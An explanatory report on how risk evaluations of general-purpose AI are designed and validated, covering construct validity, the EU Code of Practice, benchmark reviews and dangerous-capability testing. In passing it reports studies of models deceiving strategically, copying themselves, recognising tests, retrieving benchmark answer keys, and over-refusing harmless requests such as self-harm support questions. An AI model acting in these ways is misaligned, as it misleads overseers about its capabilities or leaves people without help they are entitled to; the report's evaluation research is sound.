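# Valid and Reproducible Risk Evaluations for General-Purpose AI

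## What a risk evaluation is and what makes one rigorous

A risk evaluation is a test that provides evidence about harm a general-purpose AI model could cause or enable. General-purpose models, such as those behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, can do many kinds of tasks, and companies can build them into many products. The harms in question are severe: help with a biological weapon, large cyberattacks, manipulation of whole populations, or people losing the ability to direct a model or shut it down. Developers run these evaluations before they release a model, and European Union law now requires them for the most advanced models. Several governments have also set up institutes that run their own.

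The tasks in a risk evaluation often look just like those in an ordinary performance test, but the results are used to draw a different kind of conclusion. A buyer can use a set of programming problems to find out which model writes better code, and loses some money if the ranking is wrong. A developer can use the same set to see whether a model is getting close to the skill needed for writing malware. The developer then has to draw a conclusion about what people outside the company, some of them hostile, would do with the model, which nobody has yet observed. Faults that lower the score, such as a broken tool or too small a computing budget, can also go unnoticed in a risk evaluation, because a low score usually allows the release to go ahead. In a performance test, a low score is bad news for the developer, who will look for the cause.

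Some risk evaluations measure a model's capability (what it can do), and others measure its propensity (what it tends to do) (Paskov, Berglund and colleagues, *GPAI Evaluations Standards Taskforce*, 2024). The Joint Research Centre, the European Commission's in-house science service, argues that capability tests alone are not enough for the largest risks, and proposes pairing them with safety benchmarks.

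### The main kinds

Question sets are the cheapest kind of evaluation. An evaluator asks the model hundreds of fixed questions, and a grader (a rule, a person or another model) marks the answers. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, run in the same way on many models.

In agent tasks, the model gets a goal, a computer and some tools, and works through many steps by itself. OpenAI points out that performance depends on both the model and the "harness", the surrounding software that affects how the model uses tools, keeps track of information and recovers from mistakes. NAAIMES (2026), an international network of government bodies that test AI, adds that evaluators must also ensure that the agent is reliable and that the sandbox, the sealed-off environment in which it works, is configured correctly.

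In red-teaming, testers act as attackers and look for ways around a model's safeguards. Finding one shows that the safeguards can be bypassed. Finding none is weaker evidence, because that result depends heavily on who was looking and for how long.

Studies with people measure uplift, which is how much better people do a task with the model than with the tools they already have. Researchers typically assign volunteers at random to work with or without the model and compare the two groups. Such studies are slow and expensive, but they directly measure how much the model helps people, which an evaluator can only guess from the model's answers to a question set.

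### One cyber evaluation from scenario to decision

Suppose a developer must decide whether to release a new model with its ordinary safeguards. (The example and its numbers are invented.) The team starts from a risk scenario, which is a description of how the model could lead to harm. In this scenario, a small criminal group with little technical skill uses the model to find an unknown flaw in a hospital's remote-access software, breaks in, locks the patient records and demands a ransom.

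The team uses the scenario to pick a construct, the abstract quality that the test should measure. Here the construct is skill at finding and exploiting software flaws without expert help. The team then builds 40 tasks. In each task, the model works as an agent in a sandbox that holds a program with a planted flaw, and it can read a hidden string of text only by exploiting that flaw. A grader checks whether the model returned the string. The model succeeds on 12 tasks, or 30%, which is below the alarm threshold of 40% that the team had set beforehand. The team therefore claims that the model cannot yet reliably carry out the break-in for an unskilled group, and management approves the release.

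Any step in this reasoning can be wrong, starting with the scenario. If criminal groups can already buy stolen passwords to hospital networks, difficulty finding flaws was never what held them back, and even a perfect measurement of flaw-finding ability would be of little use in assessing the risk of ransom attacks.

The tasks may also fit the construct badly. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) describes two such faults. Construct underrepresentation means that the test covers only part of the quality it is meant to measure. For example, all 40 flaws might be textbook types in small programs, while the hospital's software runs to a million lines. Construct-irrelevant variance means that scores vary for reasons unrelated to the quality, such as an overly strict answer format. *The Evaluation Differential* (2026) discusses a case in which a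 model recognises a benchmark and retrieves its answer key, so that the score partly measures skill at web research.

The process that turns attempts into a score can also introduce errors. The sandbox may crash, the grader may reject a correct string, or the model may score zero on a task it could have solved because it refused to try. Chance also affects the score. If the 40 tasks are a random sample from a larger pool of similar ones, 12 successes are compatible with a true success rate from about 18% to 45% (a 95% confidence interval), and the alarm threshold lies inside that range. The score can also change when the same test is run again. Paskov and colleagues cite an experiment in which GPQA, a set of hard science questions, gave noisy results over ten runs with the same prompting method.

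The claim about the model also covers its use outside the sandbox, where attackers may have options that the test did not allow. If a model solves a task on 5% of attempts, a tester who allows one attempt will most likely record a failure, but a criminal who can make 50 independent attempts has about a 92% chance (1 − 0.95⁵⁰) of succeeding at least once. Meta tested whether its Llama 3 model complied with requests for harmful content, but Paskov and colleagues object that the tests did not account for users removing the safeguards, which they can do cheaply by fine-tuning (further training on a small set of examples). *The Evaluation Differential* argues more broadly that system cards, the reports that developers publish with their models, present observed behaviour alongside safety conclusions but rarely explain how the conclusions follow from the behaviour.

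Even if the claim is correct, management still has to judge how many such groups exist, how much damage they could do, and whether the company would spot them before it can make a decision. The 40% threshold was also a judgement. Such thresholds are a core part of leading developers' safety policies, according to *Frontier Capability Assessments* (2025), a report from the Frontier Model Forum, the developers' industry body, and crossing one informs decisions about what to do next. *Best Practices for Evaluations and Evaluation Suites*, from Irregular, a company that tests AI models for security risks, therefore recommends first settling which decision depends on the test, then specifying the risk scenarios, and only then designing the tasks.

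### Four properties of a sound result

Construct validity is how far a score supports claims about the construct. In the cyber example, the question is whether success on 40 planted flaws shows skill at finding and exploiting flaws. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) breaks construct validity into parts that a team can check. The test should capture the structure of the construct, so the cyber test needs tasks for both finding and exploiting flaws. Scores should agree with other measures of the same skill (convergent validity). They should not closely track measures of different skills (discriminant validity); if the cyber score merely tracks a general coding score, the test is measuring general coding skill. The paper leaves out criterion validity, which is agreement with an accepted gold standard, because none exists for the properties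 it studies.

Internal validity is the extent to which a result is accurate within the test setting and free of methodological errors. The crashed sandbox and the faulty grader are failures of internal validity, and so is contamination, the presence of test material in the model's training data.

External validity is how far a result holds outside the test setting. Even if the team measured the 30% flawlessly, it may still know little about what an attacker could do with a bigger budget, better tools and a copy of the model with its safeguards removed.

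Reproducibility means obtaining consistent results with the same data, code, methods and conditions. It does not guarantee the other properties. If a grader rejects every string ending in a full stop, every team that runs it will get the same wrong score.

Which of these terms applies to a flaw can depend on what the evaluator claims to measure. *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* (2026) gives a cyber example in which a cap on tokens (the chunks of text a model reads and writes) stops an agent before it has finished. If the evaluator claims to measure the agent's general capacity for attacks, the cap threatens internal validity. If the claim covers only this model with these tools and this budget, the measurement is sound and the cap is a problem of external validity. The test is the same in both cases, so readers can't classify the flaw until the evaluator states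 the claim.

Writers also disagree about where construct validity belongs. Paskov and colleagues place it inside external validity, while *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* defines internal validity as scores accurately reflecting the capabilities they are supposed to measure, which includes much of what construct validity covers. Claims of internal validity in two reports can therefore mean rather different things.

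### What European law asks for

The EU's AI Act requires providers of "general-purpose AI models with systemic risk" to evaluate their models. The Act presumes that a model belongs to this class if its training took more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations, a measure of computing work. According to the European Commission, these duties began on 2 August 2025 and its powers to enforce them began on 2 August 2026. The Commission can now demand information, request access to a model to evaluate it, require measures against a risk, fine providers up to 3% of global annual turnover, and have a model restricted, withdrawn or recalled. For models already on the market when the duties began, enforcement starts in 2027, according to SCL's *EU General-Purpose AI Code of Practice now available* (2025).

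The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) allows the Commission to request access to a model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) and to everything the provider's own employees can access. The Commission may also appoint independent experts to run the evaluation, so people who had no part in the provider's own evaluation can check its score.

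The European Commission's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) describes what a good evaluation looks like, which the Act does not. Independent experts drafted the Code, and the Commission published it on 10 July 2025. Signing is voluntary, but a provider that declines must show compliance with the Act in some other way. The Code's Safety and Security chapter concerns only the few providers with the most advanced models. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI have signed the Code, and xAI has signed only the Safety and Security chapter.

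Under Appendix 3.1 of that chapter, signatories commit to conducting their model evaluations with "high scientific and technical rigour", ensuring internal validity, external validity and reproducibility. This commitment covers the full risk assessment that a provider must complete at least before placing a model on the market, but not lighter tests at other points in the model's life. The chapter's glossary defines the three properties and gives examples of how a provider may show each one.

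| Term in the Code | Definition | Examples of how a provider may show it |
|---|---|---|
| Internal validity | Results are as accurate as science allows in the test setting, with no flaws of method that could undermine them | Large enough samples; measures of statistical significance and power; disclosure of the test environment's settings; control of confounding variables; keeping test data out of training; repeat runs under varied conditions; detailed inspection of what the model did; blinding human raters or reporting how far they agree; legible reasoning traces; techniques to measure or reduce a model's ability to evade oversight; disclosure of how the team creates and manages new tests |
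| External validity | Calibration good enough for results to stand in for the model's behaviour outside the test | Documentation of the test environment, of how it diverges from the real-world context, and of how diverse it is |
| Reproducibility | The same input data, computational techniques, code and conditions yield consistent results, so that others can validate, reproduce or improve on them | Peer review or reproduction by independent third parties; secure release of data, code and documentation to the AI Office, the Commission's supervisory body for these models; use of public interfaces, technical standards and tools |

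These are examples rather than a checklist, because the glossary allows the evidence for internal and external validity to vary with the risk and the method. Reproducibility does not require publication, since a provider may give its materials to the AI Office in confidence. The glossary's entry for external validity seems less developed than its entry for internal validity. A team could document how its sandbox differs from a hospital network without learning how much those differences matter.

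The Code has no entry for construct validity. It does cover the steps before and after measurement: signatories write risk scenarios, estimate the probability and severity of harm, define risk tiers in terms of capabilities, add a safety margin, and proceed only if they find the risk acceptable. For the measurement itself, they must use methods "appropriate for the model and the systemic risk", but they have to work out for themselves whether their tasks measure the right thing. Separate provisions cover elicitation, the work of bringing out what a model can do, and some relief for small firms.

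### Suggestions for putting the standard into practice

Two months before the final Code, the nonprofit research institute RAND published *Preliminary suggestions for rigorous GPAI model evaluations* (2025), by Paskov, Byun and colleagues. It compiles practices that may promote the same three properties, drawing on machine learning, statistics, psychology, economics and biology. Some suggestions are specific to benchmarks or to uplift studies, and others apply to many kinds of test. They are arranged by stage of an evaluation, from design through implementation and execution to documentation.

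That order is useful because some mistakes are easy to fix early but impossible to fix later. In the cyber example, the team chooses its scenario, threshold and number of tasks during design. A calculation at that stage would have shown that 40 tasks were too few to tell 30% from 40%. During implementation, the team builds the sandbox and the grader, and should test both on flaws with known solutions. During execution, it repeats its runs and reads through what the agent did, which would let it catch refusals scored as failures. During documentation, it records the model version, prompts, tools and token limits, which another team needs to rerun the test and a regulator needs to know what the 30% refers to.

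The earlier taskforce proposal by Paskov and colleagues had a fourth aim, portability, which means that people at different institutions, with different hardware, should be able to run and assess the same evaluation easily. A reproducible evaluation may not be portable. The cyber test might give identical results every time on the developer's own computing cluster and still take an outside team months to set up anywhere else. They suggest "plug and play" software that works with any model or agent design, and point to Inspect, from the UK's AI Safety Institute, as a start, along with two tools from METR, a nonprofit evaluator. They argue for portability partly because the AI Act foresees evaluations by providers, by the AI Office and by independent experts acting for the Office.

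The same authors worry that fixed standards would become outdated, since models change quickly and benchmark questions leak into training data. They therefore propose a standing taskforce of vetted independent researchers, within one of the AI Act's advisory bodies, to keep the standards up to date. Appendix 3.1 names three of the authors' four aims. The fourth, portability, appears only indirectly, in the glossary's mention of public interfaces, standards and tools as ways to show reproducibility.

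People who accept all of these aims still disagree about what matters most when time and money are short. Some want evaluators to start by defining exactly what they measure. Others prioritize worst-case testing, to find the most that a model can do when a determined person uses it. A third group wants every evaluation tied to a stated context of use, with particular users, tools and safeguards. A fourth prioritizes shared public tools that anyone can run and check.

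## The view that evaluations must first define what they measure

Researchers who put definitions first want evaluators to write down what they intend to measure, called the construct, and explain how the tasks reflect it before anyone runs a model. They draw on measurement theory, which psychologists and education researchers developed because nobody can observe traits like anxiety or reading ability directly. A psychologist has to infer them from answers on a test and needs some reason to trust that inference, as does an evaluator who infers a model's skill at finding software flaws from a test with 40 planted flaws.

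### Where the idea comes from

The founding paper is *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests* (1955), by Lee Cronbach and Paul Meehl. Until then, psychologists had mostly validated a test by comparing its scores with an outcome that everyone accepted as the standard. An air force, for example, could compare scores on a pilot-selection test with how well the recruits later flew. For constructs like anxiety, which have no such outcome, Cronbach and Meehl proposed testing the measure and the theory together. They argued that a construct gets its meaning from a "nomological network", the set of lawful relations that link it to other constructs and to things people can observe. A theory of anxiety might predict that scores rise before surgery and fall after treatment. If they do, researchers can trust the test a little more. If they don't, either the test is bad or the theory is wrong, and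 researchers can't tell which from the result alone.

The concepts of construct underrepresentation and construct-irrelevant variance, the two faults that could spoil the hospital cyber test, come from Samuel Messick, a psychologist at the Educational Testing Service in the United States. Consider a multiple-choice virology exam that a developer uses to judge whether a model could help someone grow a dangerous virus. The exam underrepresents the construct because it leaves out the hands-on troubleshooting at which most beginners fail, and it introduces irrelevant variance because a model can gain points by ruling out implausible options. Messick distinguished this irrelevant easiness from irrelevant difficulty, which can make a capable model look harmless. He also insisted that validity belongs to the interpretation of a score rather than to the test, so the virology exam may still be a good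 measure of textbook knowledge.

From 1992 onward Michael Kane, another specialist in educational testing, turned this into a procedure. The evaluator writes out each inference between the performance and the decision: from answers to a score, from the score to performance on similar tasks, from those tasks to performance in the real world, and finally to an action. Each step needs its own evidence, and the weakest step deserves the most work. Kane also held that ambitious claims need more support than modest ones, so the claim that a model cannot help an unskilled gang attack a hospital needs far more evidence than the claim that it solved 12 of 40 test tasks.

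Batalis (2026), in *What Did We Actually Measure?*, draws a similar rule from laboratory biology, where students learn to ask what a paper measured and which claims those measurements support. For example, a common laboratory test can show that treated cells contain less of a protein, but that result alone doesn't establish whether the treatment slowed the protein's production or sped up its breakdown.

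Two papers from 2021 brought these ideas into machine learning. In *Measurement and Fairness*, Abigail Jacobs and Hanna Wallach looked at computer systems that score people, such as the tools some American courts use to predict reoffending. The construct these tools are meant to measure is the risk that someone will commit another crime, but the data record arrests, which also depend on where the police patrol. Jacobs and Wallach argued that many disputes about fair algorithms are really about gaps between a construct and its measure.

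In *AI and the Everything in the Whole Wide World Benchmark*, Deborah Raji and colleagues made the related complaint that researchers were treating ImageNet, a collection of labelled photographs, and GLUE, a set of language tasks, as measures of general ability to see or to understand language. The title refers to a children's book in which a Sesame Street character visits a museum that supposedly holds everything in the world. Raji and colleagues argued that no finite dataset can hold everything, so designers should make narrower claims about their benchmarks.

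### Four kinds of evidence

Content validity is the extent to which a test covers all the parts of what it is meant to measure. To make a biological weapon, a group must obtain an agent, grow it, keep it stable and spread it. If nearly all of a test's questions are about genetic design, the test has poor content validity, and adding 500 more design questions would not fix that.

An evaluator can check convergent validity by comparing two tests of deception, such as one for whether a model lies to a supervisor about its own mistakes and one for whether it hides facts in a negotiation. If both measure a general tendency to deceive, models that rank high on one should mostly rank high on the other. If they don't, "deception" may be two or more separate tendencies, which the evaluator should report separately.

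Discriminant validity is the reverse check, that scores don't track something the test isn't meant to measure. In a persuasion test, volunteers might report how far a model's messages changed their minds. If the scores follow only the length and polish of the messages, the test is measuring writing, and a developer can't use it to argue that a model has become more manipulative.

A test has predictive validity if its scores predict later outcomes. For example, models that score higher on a cyber test should go on to find more flaws in real software. Risk managers would most like to have this kind of evidence, but it is the hardest to get. Trials with people supply a little of it.

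### When a safety test tracks general capability

Evaluators can check convergent and discriminant validity together by running several tests on the same models and comparing the rankings. Suppose a developer introduces Test A to measure how safely models behave as office assistants. Researchers run it on 60 models, along with two older safety tests and an index of general capability. In the table, which uses invented numbers, 1 means two tests rank the models identically and 0 means the rankings are unrelated.

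| | Test A | Test B | Test C | General capability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Test A | 1 | 0.25 | 0.20 | 0.85 |
| Test B | 0.25 | 1 | 0.60 | 0.30 |
| Test C | 0.20 | 0.60 | 1 | 0.15 |

Test A correlates far more strongly with general capability than with either of the other safety tests. Even its weak correlation with Test B may have nothing to do with safety. If the two tests had only capability in common, their expected correlation would be 0.85 × 0.30, or about 0.26, which is almost exactly the figure in the table. For Tests B and C, the same calculation gives 0.30 × 0.15, or about 0.05. Their actual correlation is 0.60, so they must share something else, which may well be safety.

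In 2024 Richard Ren and colleagues ran this kind of check on real benchmarks in their paper *Safetywashing*. They reduced each model's results on standard capability benchmarks to a single score and compared it with the model's results on safety benchmarks, across dozens of models. Scores on many of the safety benchmarks correlated closely with capability. A developer could therefore train a bigger model and advertise its higher safety scores as progress on safety without having done any safety work. Ren and colleagues called this safetywashing and proposed that safety researchers focus on properties that do not improve automatically as models become more capable.

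A safety test can still be useful when its scores correlate highly with general capability. A model that knows more will repeat fewer falsehoods, which is good for its users whatever the cause. For tests of dangerous capabilities, some correlation is a good sign, because a model with broad knowledge of biology should also know more about pathogens. The correlation becomes a problem when it is so high that the general index could replace the test.

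### How often benchmark designers make the case

In *Measuring what Matters*, Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025) reviewed how well designers of language-model benchmarks justify their claims. They started with 46,114 articles from six leading conferences in machine learning and language processing. A keyword search reduced these to 2,189, and GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model, screened out all but 522. Twenty-nine expert reviewers then selected the 445 that introduced or substantially changed a benchmark and answered a set of questions about each.

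Two people reviewed a random sample of 46 articles. Their agreement averaged 0.524, where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect. That is moderate at best, so small differences between the review's percentages mean little, but the main gaps are too large for reviewer disagreement to explain.

Most of the articles (78.2%) defined what they set out to measure. The reviewers judged 47.8% of those definitions to be contested, so only about 41% of all the benchmarks had a widely agreed definition. Definitions were often contested in benchmarks for alignment (whether a model behaves as its developers intend), which had targets such as "harmlessness". Just over half of the articles (53.4%) offered any evidence of construct validity, and only 16.0% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests when comparing models.

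The benchmarks often used convenient tasks rather than representative ones. Fewer than 10% used complete real-world tasks, and 12.3% took all their items from readily available datasets. Bean and colleagues give the example of AIME, a mathematics exam that bans calculators and so uses numbers that are easy to work with by hand. A model's score on AIME questions would therefore not predict how well it handles larger numbers.

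The review ends with eight recommendations, each with a checklist. The right-hand column below applies them to the hospital cyber test.

| Recommendation | What it involves | In the hospital cyber test |
|---|---|---|
| Define the phenomenon | Give a working definition, with its scope, exclusions and parts | Define the skill as finding and exploiting flaws, and score the two parts separately |
| Measure only the phenomenon | Control for unrelated skills and for strict answer formats | Check first that the model can operate the sandbox's tools |
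| Build a representative dataset | Sample from a defined range of tasks and check their quality | Draw the flaws from a catalogue of those that attackers have exploited |
| Acknowledge the limits of reused data | Report the source's weaknesses and compare old and new results | Disclose any tasks from public hacking contests |
| Prepare for contamination | Test for leaks and hold some items back | Keep a set of flaws that nobody has published |
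| Use statistical methods | Justify the sample size and report uncertainty | Give the range around the 30% |
| Analyse the errors | Sort failures by cause | Separate refusals and crashes from lack of skill |
| Justify construct validity | Explain the choice of tasks and metrics, and compare other tests | Explain why small programs with planted flaws can stand in for hospital software |

Bean and colleagues apply the list to GSM8K, a popular set of grade-school maths problems. They find it generally valid as a test of grade-school maths, although models do markedly worse on new problems of the same kind, probably because the originals have leaked into training data. They are more critical of treating a GSM8K score as a measure of logical reasoning.

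The review covers only conference papers, so it excludes benchmarks that AI companies release without formal peer review. Alignment accounts for just 8.1% of the sample. The percentages therefore describe how academics design benchmarks, and developers' own risk evaluations could be better or worse.

### Fifty-six benchmarks compared

Bean and colleagues examined the evidence that designers had offered, while Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, collected new evidence by running 53 models on 56 benchmarks. Seventeen covered capabilities such as reasoning and knowledge, and 39 covered safety topics such as bias, privacy and refusal. They grouped benchmarks that claimed to measure similar things under a shared label, then checked whether benchmarks ranked the models similarly within each label and differently between labels. They dropped four benchmarks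 on which the models scored too similarly and four on which formatting problems distorted the rankings, leaving 48.

Capability benchmarks with the same label consistently ranked models in a similar order. But among safety benchmarks labelled refusal, bias or safety detection, the correlations between rankings varied widely and were often near zero or negative. A buyer who picks the least biased model on one bias benchmark may therefore get one that performs poorly on another.

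The capability benchmarks had the opposite weakness, since reasoning and knowledge benchmarks correlated as strongly across the two categories as within them. The two labels may therefore not measure separate abilities. Benchmarks for ethics, bias, privacy and unsafe behaviour also correlated more strongly with capability benchmarks than with others in their own category, much as Ren and colleagues would have predicted. For privacy and unsafe behaviour the correlation was strongly negative, so more capable models did worse.

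Desai and colleagues repeated the analysis on individual questions. For each pair of benchmarks, they fitted one statistical model that gave each AI model a single underlying ability and another that gave it a separate ability for each benchmark. They hid a fifth of the answers and compared how well the two statistical models predicted them. On a score where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, separate abilities improved prediction by only 0.012 for pairs of capability benchmarks with the same label. The gain was 0.032 for pairs of safety benchmarks with the same label, which again suggests that the safety labels cover a mixture of things.

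The way a benchmark scores its answers also mattered, sometimes more than its subject. Benchmarks that used another AI model as the grader produced similar rankings whatever they were meant to measure, a large-scale example of Messick's irrelevant variance. Once the analysis controlled for whether two benchmarks both used an AI grader, a shared topic no longer predicted similar rankings.

BBQ, a widely used benchmark for social bias, looks mislabelled. A typical item tells a short story about Maria and John going to the gym and asks which of them is strong. The right answer is that the story doesn't give enough information to tell. A prejudiced model may choose John, but so may a model that reasons badly. BBQ accuracy correlated more strongly with reasoning benchmarks than with other bias benchmarks (a difference in correlation of 0.15, 95% confidence interval 0.07 to 0.23). Desai and colleagues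 note that this score is often the only bias result developers report when they release a commercial model.

These findings held for models from before and after October 2024. However, the study left out tasks that need more than one exchange with the model, so it includes nothing like the agent tests that developers use to assess cyberattack risk. Low agreement between safety benchmarks could also mean that "bias" covers several legitimate concepts, each of which some benchmark measures well. Desai and colleagues accept this and don't treat weak correlations as proof of bad design. They also did not remove the effect of general ability, which raises scores on almost every benchmark and could explain why reasoning and knowledge look so alike.

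### A statistical model that separates size from skill

Kearns (2025), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, tackles general ability directly. The starting point is the latent factor model, which psychologists have long used to estimate mental abilities from test scores:

x = Lf + e

Here x is the list of one model's scores on several benchmarks, and f is a shorter list of its underlying capabilities, which nobody can observe. L is a grid of numbers, called loadings, that measure how strongly each capability affects each benchmark score, and e is error. Researchers estimate L from the scores of many models. There is convergent validity if two mathematics benchmarks both load heavily on one capability, and discriminant validity if a geography quiz loads on it much less.

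When researchers apply this to language models, one factor tends to explain much more of the variation in scores than the others. Ilić and Gignac (2024) analysed 591 models and found a single factor that accounted for 65.6% of the variation. Kearns argues that such factors are largely proxies for model size. Psychologists never needed a term for size in their equations because people have no equivalent of a parameter count.

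Computer scientists have a rival method based on scaling laws, the regular relations between a model's size and its performance. In the version that Kearns examines, they compress a model's known scores into a few numbers, treat those numbers as its capabilities, and use them to predict its scores on other benchmarks. The compression makes no allowance for error, so if the answers to one benchmark have leaked, the inflated score becomes part of the estimated capability.

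Kearns's "structured capabilities" model combines the two. In it, size influences capabilities, and capabilities produce scores, with some measurement error. On results from a public leaderboard of open models, the model fitted better than the latent factor model on measures that penalise needless complexity, and it did not produce the dominant factor. It also predicted scores on unseen benchmarks more accurately than the scaling-law method.

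A risk evaluator could in principle use such a statistical model to test whether a cyber score measures anything beyond the AI model's size. However, Kearns tested it on ordinary capability benchmarks, and notes that every method in this family assumes the AI models in the data are a fair sample of some population. That assumption may fail because developers may release only the models that did well in their own tests, and because each new generation changes the mix.

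### Grading the evidence on loss of control

For risks such as deception or resistance to shutdown, there are too few tests to correlate, so reviewers have to judge each study by reading it. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* did this for 19 studies of eight properties that could help a model escape human control. It made 25 assessments because some studies covered several properties.

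Three of the review's authors independently rated each assessment as reasonable, cautionary or insufficient on construct validity, content validity (which the review treats separately) and external validity. A majority vote settled disagreements. Any "insufficient" rating made the finding "speculative". Mostly cautionary ratings made it "weakly plausible" if the study found the property and "weakly implausible" if it did not. A finding needed mostly reasonable ratings to be labelled "highly plausible" or "highly implausible". These labels describe the quality and direction of the evidence, not the likelihood of loss of control.

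None of the eight properties was rated highly plausible or highly implausible. Six were rated weakly plausible, including strategic deception, which had seven assessments. The evidence on autonomous replication, a model's ability to copy itself and keep the copies running, was mixed and was rated speculative. No study received a reasonable rating for external validity.

Situational awareness, meaning a model's knowledge of itself and its circumstances, shows why it matters what a test measures. Several studies found that models could recognise tests or describe their own training. The reviewers objected that a model might have memorised public benchmarks or learned stock phrases about itself. Scores on one situational awareness test also rose with scores on MMLU, a general knowledge exam, so the test may partly measure knowledge. The reviewers' verdict was "weakly implausible". They also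 worked out how stricter and more generous raters would have scored the same studies, and the verdict ranged from "highly implausible" to "weakly plausible". Situational awareness was the only property whose verdict changed between implausible and plausible.

The grades depend heavily on judgement, and the authors devised the aggregation rules themselves. The review covers only models released up to mid-2025, so it is a poor guide to what current models can do. Its lasting contribution is probably its method, because anyone can apply the same questions to newer studies and see where they disagree with the ratings.

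### Refusal rates as a wrong metric

A test can have a sensible topic and realistic tasks and still measure the wrong thing. Anthropic's *Building strong safety evaluations* (2026) acknowledges that when the company calls a model safer than the last one, it means the model did better on tests somebody built. It defines a safety evaluation as one that measures a model's propensity to cause or contribute to harm, but many developers have instead measured how often a model refuses.

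In *Anthropic Warns AI Safety Scores Can Be Misleading*, Ryan reports Anthropic's example of a model that refuses every question about suicide and self-harm. The model would get an excellent refusal score but leave a person in crisis without support or any direction towards human help. Anthropic counts this as a failure in itself and recommends measuring both compliance with harmful requests and rejection of harmless ones.

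The rankings Desai and colleagues collected support this advice. Models that scored well on refusal tended to score badly on over-refusal benchmarks, which test whether a model refuses reasonable requests. A developer who reports only the refusal rate can therefore improve it by making the model refuse more requests of every kind, including reasonable ones.

The habit is common. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (Yu, Engelmann and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 210 safety benchmarks and found that 79% relied mainly or wholly on pass-or-fail rates. Only 36 distinguished between more and less severe harm, and only 14 of those gave a principled reason for their severity levels. Yu and colleagues also object that refusal rates ignore how often people make each kind of request, and suggest multiplying the share of requests that a model fails to refuse by how common such requests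 are in real use. If a model fails to refuse 5% of requests in two categories, and one category is a thousand times more common, users will encounter a thousand times as many failures in that category. This correction still counts every failure to refuse as a harm, so it would not fix the problem in the self-harm example.

To do that, evaluators need to say what a good answer looks like. In *What we look for in a wellbeing evaluation*, Anthropic asks designers to state exactly what counts as a pass, separate severe cases from mild ones, and split a broad quality into several parts, each graded pass or fail. It also asks them to check AI graders against human experts. Transluce, a nonprofit research group, took a similar approach in August 2026 when it simulated more than 50,000 conversations between people in mental health crises and 77 AI model versions. The study covered 14 behaviours and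 found that newer models had become much better at responding to obvious crises but sometimes still struggled with creative writing and role-play about suicide, a difference that a single refusal rate would have hidden.

### Defining a capability without an agreed theory

Cronbach and Meehl's method requires a theory that makes predictions, but there is no agreed theory of "dangerous capability", or even of what it means for a language model to have a capability. Researchers who fine-tuned models on a narrow task were surprised when the models misbehaved in unrelated areas, and *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* cites their surprise as a sign of how little the field can predict. It also cites Christopher Summerfield and colleagues, who compare research on scheming AI with the ape-language studies of the 1970s and argue that both risk reading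 human-like intentions into behaviour without enough theory or experimental control.

Without a theory, a failed validity check is hard to interpret. If two deception tests give conflicting results, one test may be bad, or deception may not be a single thing. A developer could also use the demand for validity to dismiss every alarming result on the grounds that the construct was unclear. The loss-of-control review explicitly rejects that reasoning and treats weak evidence as a reason to look for better evidence.

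A more radical response is to do without constructs. This works when a model succeeds at a dangerous task, but definitions matter more when it fails and the result is reassuring. If a model breaks into a faithful copy of a hospital's system, the developer has learned something alarming, whatever it calls the skill. A model that fails on the copy might still succeed on another hospital's system, and to rule that out the developer needs some account of what the two systems have in common.

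Defenders of measurement theory reply that evaluators can state their own theory of the capability, even if nobody else shares it yet. The philosophers Jacqueline Harding and Nathaniel Sharadin (2024) propose, as a general starting point, that a model has a capability if it would reliably succeed at the task when it tried. "Trying" needs a technical definition suited to machines. On this account, a low score shows a lack of capability only if the evaluator has grounds to think the model was trying. Bean and colleagues add that where a term has no accepted meaning, designers can at least say what it excludes. For example, they can say that repeating memorised answers does not count as reasoning.

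The theory for the hospital test could fit on a page. The team might say that the skill consists of finding a flaw and writing code that exploits it, that success falls as programs get larger, and that extra computing time makes little difference beyond a certain point. Each claim could be wrong, but outsiders can test it. If another group hides the same flaws in much larger programs and the model still solves 30% of the tasks, the developer can no longer assume that the size of the hospital's software protects it.

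## The view that evaluations should seek the worst case

After defining a skill, a team must decide how hard to try to elicit it from the model. Leading laboratories, METR and the UK's AI Security Institute (the AI Safety Institute until 2025) argue that a safety decision depends on the most a model could do with a skilled user. On this view, evaluators should start from a risk scenario and then try to elicit the model's full capability.

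When a developer releases a model to a great many people, a few of them will be skilled, patient and hostile. They will write their own prompts, attach their own tools and try again after failures, and once one of them finds a method that works, others can copy it. The developer can learn little about what this group could do from an average user's results. People also keep finding better ways to use a model after its release, and a developer that has published the weights can't take them back.

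No test measures this upper limit directly. A failed attempt shows only that the model couldn't do the task under the conditions the evaluators tried. To conclude that it can't do the task at all, they have to argue that they tried at least as hard as an attacker would.

### How the approach developed

Toby Shevlane and colleagues from Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Anthropic, universities and nonprofits set out the approach in *Model evaluation for extreme risks* (2023). As a rule of thumb, they proposed treating a model as highly dangerous if its capabilities would be enough for extreme harm, assuming that somebody misuses it or that the model itself pursues harmful ends. Evaluators who follow the rule don't have to estimate how likely misuse is before they report that a model is dangerous.

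Mary Phuong and colleagues at Google DeepMind tried this on the company's Gemini 1.0 models in *Evaluating Frontier Models for Dangerous Capabilities* (2024). They tested the models' persuasion and cyberattack skills, and their ability to spread copies of themselves and reason about themselves. They found no strong dangerous capabilities, only early signs of them. They split long tasks into milestones, so they could also see how far a model got when it failed.

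Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, OpenAI's Preparedness Framework and Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework turned the idea into company rules. Each names capabilities that require stronger protections. California law now requires large developers to publish such a framework, and signatories of the EU's Code of Practice must write one.

METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025) is a template that developers can adapt, though METR does not present it as its ideal. One of its risk tiers covers models that could carry out damaging cyberattacks by themselves for no more than human experts would cost. In the August 2025 version, the measurable threshold for this tier is that the model, with good elicitation, can solve with 50% reliability cyber challenges that would take a median human expert eight hours. The developer would have to secure the model's weights against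 most thieves before building it, and check customers' identities before offering them its advanced cyber skills.

### From a scenario to a test

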